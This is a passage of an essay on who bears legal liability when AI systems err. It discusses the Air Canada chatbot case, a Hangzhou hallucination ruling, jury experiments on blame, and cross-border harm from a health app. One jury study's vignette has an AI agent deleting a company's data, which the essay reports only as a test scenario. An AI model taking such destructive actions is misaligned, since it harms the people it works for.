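At the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so had caused a loss. The loss was the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt paid for the flights and the $979.48 they would have cost at the bereavement fare.

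Liang had a weaker case. The court held that the AI's promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company (Song and Wu, 2026, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*). The company had not used the model to make offers or indicated that it would stand by what the model generated, and a user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

The court then considered whether the company had been careless about the false information. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The court found these measures sufficient. Liang also had no evidence of a missed application or any other loss.

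Liang's claim would probably have failed in British Columbia too, since a claim like Moffatt's requires the claimant to have suffered a loss. Moffatt's chances in Hangzhou are harder to judge. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, so customers had more reason to trust it than they would have to trust a chatbot that will discuss anything. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and a company that had documented its precautions might have done better in either place.

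METI's guide includes a similar imaginary case, in which a company's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that a product qualifies for a public subsidy. The guide calls for a high standard of care because the subsidy is an important reason to buy. But it also says that if the company told customers in advance that they were dealing with an AI that may make mistakes, this would count in its favour. That could be generous to companies, because a general warning that the chatbot may be wrong leaves customers to double-check its answers, which the Canadian tribunal did not expect of Moffatt.

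Chinese courts do sometimes find AI companies liable. Ivy Liang, a lawyer who has written about the Hangzhou ruling, also describes a platform that let users train models on pictures of the superhero Ultraman. A court held the platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement.

### Where fault goes when the AI can't have any

If a court can't assign fault to an AI, people who blame the AI have to assign that fault to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, from November 2026, tested who gets it, using 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each judged two of four stories, including one where an AI agent deletes a company's data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

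In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Assigning fault to the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with how much agency participants perceived in the AI systems they used and 0.11 with how much experience they perceived, neither distinguishable from zero.

In the second round, people had to reassign the AI's share of the fault in 97 judgments. In 71 of them (73%), they did not assign all of it to the company, and they gave the victim, the user or both more fault than before. The victim's share rose in 40.

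In one story, an editor uses an AI system on an author's unpublished manuscript, which then leaks. Three participants all first assigned 10% to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, then revised these shares in different ways. The last two columns of the table show how much the author could collect from the AI company for a $100,000 loss if the editor had no money.

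| Author / company / editor after the AI's removal | Company pays only its own share | Company also covers the editor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which is how American courts usually divide the share of someone who can't pay. The third raised the author's fault from 10% to 25% and lowered the company's, although the author's behaviour had not changed. The last column shows joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect full compensation from any one of the parties at fault. The researchers recommend it for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. It would protect the author if the editor couldn't pay, but not if jurors shifted fault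 onto the author.

The 73% figure overstates the problem because it counts every case where the company did not take on the AI's whole share as misplaced blame. About a quarter of the 97 judgments came from two stories in which the researchers gave the company no causal role, so blaming the user more may be reasonable in those cases. If the standard is proportional scaling instead, fault shifted towards the victim or user in only 27% of cases. There was also no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may just come from people reconsidering their answers. Participants also answered individually online, whereas real jurors deliberate together.

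In a third round, the researchers told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on compensation. For example, a victim may get nothing if 50% or more of the fault is theirs. Few people adjusted their findings to avoid such a result. Among participants who were told about such a rule, 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among those who were not. One participant made what they called "a small adjustment", lowering a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which preserved the compensation.

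Misplaced blame can also fall on manufacturers. Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 trial judges descriptions of an accident that differed only in whether a human or a machine was driving. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving vehicle than to the one with a human driver, and treated the same injuries as more serious when the vehicle drove itself. So legal training does not remove the tendency to judge machines differently, and here that tendency would cost manufacturers money.

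A randomized trial in South Korea should show whether ordinary people do the same. Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, recruited 6,200 adults to watch animated crashes, divide the fault, and set damages for pain and suffering. Some first watched a short video explaining that liability encourages companies to prevent accidents. The researchers finished collecting data in March 2026 but have not posted results. In a pilot with 300 people, they found some evidence that participants were biased against self-driving cars when dividing fault, but not when setting damages. The information participants received made no detectable difference.

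The trial also compares legal terms with everyday language, which could show whether people judge differently when they think about the law. But the researchers recruited the 2,000 people in the everyday-language group separately and later, so any difference between the groups could have other causes.

### Whether the law should follow public blame

*The Utility of Desert* (1997), by the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley, makes the best-known case for following public intuitions in criminal law. They argue that people obey the law partly because they regard it as a moral guide, not only because they fear punishment. When courts keep reaching results that the community thinks unjust, the law loses that credibility, and people become less willing to help the police, accept verdicts, or trust the law when they aren't sure what is right.

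This gives courts a reason not to convict an innocent programmer just because somebody has died, and not to acquit a user who ordered an AI to steal. That reason applies less well to compensation. Drivers know that insurers pay for crashes they didn't cause, and this doesn't make people respect the law less. A company can pay Lena under a strict liability rule without a court declaring that the company did something wrong. Such a rule may still leave a retribution gap if people want someone punished.

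The case for resisting public blame is that people sometimes blame the wrong party, and those who benefit may be able to encourage the mistake. Suppose a court let jurors assign 15% of the fault to the AI. The victim would then bear $15,000 of a $100,000 loss, and a company could save money by persuading jurors that its product acted on its own. AB 316 prevents the company from making that argument in court, although jurors may still shift blame to a user who happened to be nearby.

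These two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because people can blame one party and want another to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, people were considerably more willing to accept self-driving cars if manufacturers or software developers, rather than drivers, were responsible for accidents. Yet Chinese and South Korean participants in the driverless-taxi experiments held passengers partly responsible after a crash. Someone could think both that a passenger should have been more careful and that the company should pay for the injury.

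A sensible compromise is to give public intuitions more weight the closer a legal decision comes to condemnation. To punish someone as a criminal is to say that they deserve to suffer, so a wide gap between the verdict and public opinion should worry a legislature, even if the verdict is right. The choice between strict liability and fault depends less on public views of blame than on who can prevent accidents, who can insure against them, and how hard it is for victims to prove what went wrong.

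If intuitions differ between countries, Robinson and Darley's argument could support different laws, because each country's courts would need credibility with their own public. But the argument relies on shared intuitions, and Robinson has since argued that agreement is strongest on core wrongs such as assault and theft. Intuitions about blame for AI are newer and less settled, and people within each country disagree about it. A legislature that copied the majority's view might lose credibility with everyone else.

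The existing experiments are also a poor guide to legislation because most measured whom people blame, not who they think should pay. The Japanese students who held the new principal partly responsible, for instance, might not have made that principal pay the hospital bill. So even if two cultures reliably differ in whom they blame, both might accept the same compensation rule. The difference would matter more for remedies other than money, such as a court-ordered public apology from the company's president.

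The law may also shape people's intuitions about blame. If a country has made car owners pay for crashes for decades, its people may come to think owners are responsible. A legislature that follows public opinion could then partly be following its own earlier decisions. Surveys taken before and after the EU's new rules take effect could test this by measuring whether more Europeans come to expect software companies to pay.

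### An injury that crosses borders

Suppose a Californian company sells a health app in Japan and Germany. Hana in Osaka and Jonas in Berlin ask it the same question about a medicine. It tells both to take double the safe dose, and both end up in hospital.

Hana can probably sue in Japan. According to METI, Japanese courts have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does business in Japan, and offering a service in Japanese is an important sign that it does. The courts also have jurisdiction if the harm happened in Japan, unless harm there was not ordinarily foreseeable. They normally apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, so Japanese law would govern her case. Because the app is not a movable thing, she would have to prove that the company was at fault.

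Jonas has an easier case. The EU's Rome II Regulation generally applies the law of the country where the victim of a defective product lives, if the maker marketed the product there. German law therefore governs Jonas's claim, and the Californian company is probably strictly liable if it launched the app after the new Directive took effect. If the company ignores the claim, an importer or authorised representative within the EU might have to pay instead.

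Suppose Hana was visiting Berlin when she took the double dose. If she sued in Germany, the court would probably apply Japanese law, because she lives in Japan and the company sold the app there. She would then have to prove fault and Jonas would not, even if the same mistake had put them both in the same hospital. Suing in Japan might not help. METI notes that even if a Japanese court decided that German law governed the case, it could not award damages for something that would not be unlawful under Japanese law.

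Where the developer is based does not by itself decide which law applies. AB 316 would help Hana only if Californian law applied. She could try suing in California, where the company's records and money are, but courts there weigh the interests of the places involved and might still choose Japanese law. The app's terms of use may name a court or a law, but consumer protection rules can limit such clauses. The European Union also bars companies from using a contract to exclude liability under its Directive.

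If Hana wins a judgment in Japan but the company has no assets there, she will have to ask an American court to enforce it, and the court may refuse. Companies have similar protection in Japan, where courts enforce foreign judgments only if they are final, are compatible with Japanese public policy, and meet certain other conditions.

A harmonised rule would treat Hana and Jonas alike, and the company would need to insure against only one kind of claim. The European Union has had common product liability rules since 1985, partly because differences between national laws could distort competition. The new Directive forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules on the matters it covers, unless it allows an exception. This ban also stops a country from attracting AI companies by offering its injured citizens less protection.

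Harmonisation makes a bad rule more damaging because everybody adopts it, and nobody yet knows whether strict liability will make software safer or mainly make it more expensive. As long as the EU and China follow different rules, researchers can compare accidents, prices and new products in the two places. Countries also have good reasons, unrelated to blame, for having different rules. Where public insurance covers hospital care and lost wages, a victim depends less on winning a lawsuit than in a country where an injury can lead to bankruptcy.

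The EU's own rules leave some questions to its member states. National law still determines whether victims get money for pain and suffering. Member states may also hold companies liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although new measures of this kind must be limited to particular products and serve the public interest. This mix of shared and national rules is a reasonable model for a wider agreement. Countries could agree that the victim of a defective AI product should not have to prove fault, wherever the developer is based, and that no company can avoid liability by blaming the AI. Each country could still set its own awards for pain and suffering and decide whether a court can order a company's president to apologise.
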